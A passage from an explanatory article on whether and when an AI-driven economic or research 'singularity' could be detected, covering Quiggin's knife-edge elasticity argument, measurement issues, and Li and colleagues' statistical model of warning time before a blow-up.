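|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 32 |

If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. If it is above 1, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, which then grows at closer to the pace of Moore's law. Steady growth of about 3 percent a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, which is why Quiggin calls it a knife-edge. He suggests it might stay there if many problems are like weather forecasting, where each small improvement takes many times more computation.

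Measuring the elasticity is difficult. In a comment on Quiggin's *Singularity review repost* (2012), J. W. Mason pointed out that the value of all computers in the United States rose by 3 percent between 2001 and 2011, while their quantity, adjusted for quality, rose by 133 percent. These figures imply an elasticity of about 1.04. But statisticians count a machine that is twice as fast as if it were two machines. If people spend the same amount every year on faster computers, the measured elasticity is 1 whether or not the extra speed helps them.

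The past value may also be a poor guide, because AI can do kinds of work that earlier computers could not. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a repost from November, Quiggin (2026) accepts that AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrived. He finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform coding and mathematics, leave most other fields unchanged, and lose investors most of their money, but says no one can be sure. This conclusion is more modest than his October title. He identifies what to measure but does not derive a date 20 years away.

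Economic tests would also detect a singularity late. Smith notes that companies usually adopt a technology only once it becomes useful enough, and that their productivity then rises quickly before leveling off. AI could speed up research inside a few laboratories for some time before national statistics changed.

### How long an observer would have to wait

Li and colleagues calculated how soon someone who watched the research itself could recognise an explosion. They replaced the smooth growth in Chan and colleagues' feedback equation with separate discoveries. Each discovery raises capability by the same percentage and shortens the average wait for the next, but the actual waits are random, so the model gives a probability distribution for the blow-up date.

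Their observer records the waits and decides once whether progress is accelerating or growing at a steady exponential rate, with at most a 5 percent chance of error whichever is true. The table gives all times in months.

| Gain per discovery | Average time to blow-up | 90% range | Discoveries needed | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
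| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

A discovery that adds 1 percent shortens the next expected wait by only 0.4 percent, which random variation easily hides. After 130 of these, discoveries arrive about 1.7 times as fast as at the start, and an observer can be fairly sure that a singularity has begun. A doubling shortens the next expected wait by 24 percent, so nine are enough, but by then discoveries arrive 11 times as fast and less than two months remain on average. Many small steps therefore give a much earlier warning than a few large ones, and also make the date easier to predict.

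These numbers illustrate a model and are not forecasts. Nobody knows how large a typical discovery in AI research is, or even what should count as one. The model also assumes that AI already does all the research, which is not true at Anthropic or OpenAI, and that better AI helps the research immediately.

A real observer would also have a harder task than the one in the model, who sees every discovery, knows the original pace, and knows how strong any acceleration would be. Li and colleagues suspect that not knowing the original pace would raise the number of discoveries needed by about 60 percent, though they have not proved it. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of discoveries could rule it out. The model also considers only steady growth and continuous acceleration, but METR's data could reflect a single jump in speed.

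With doublings, the standard deviation of the time left before the blow-up is always about 37 percent of the expected time, so waiting does not make the prediction more precise in relative terms. In this model, a government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing in time must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The calculation begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so that government would have less than a 95 percent chance even if it started immediately.
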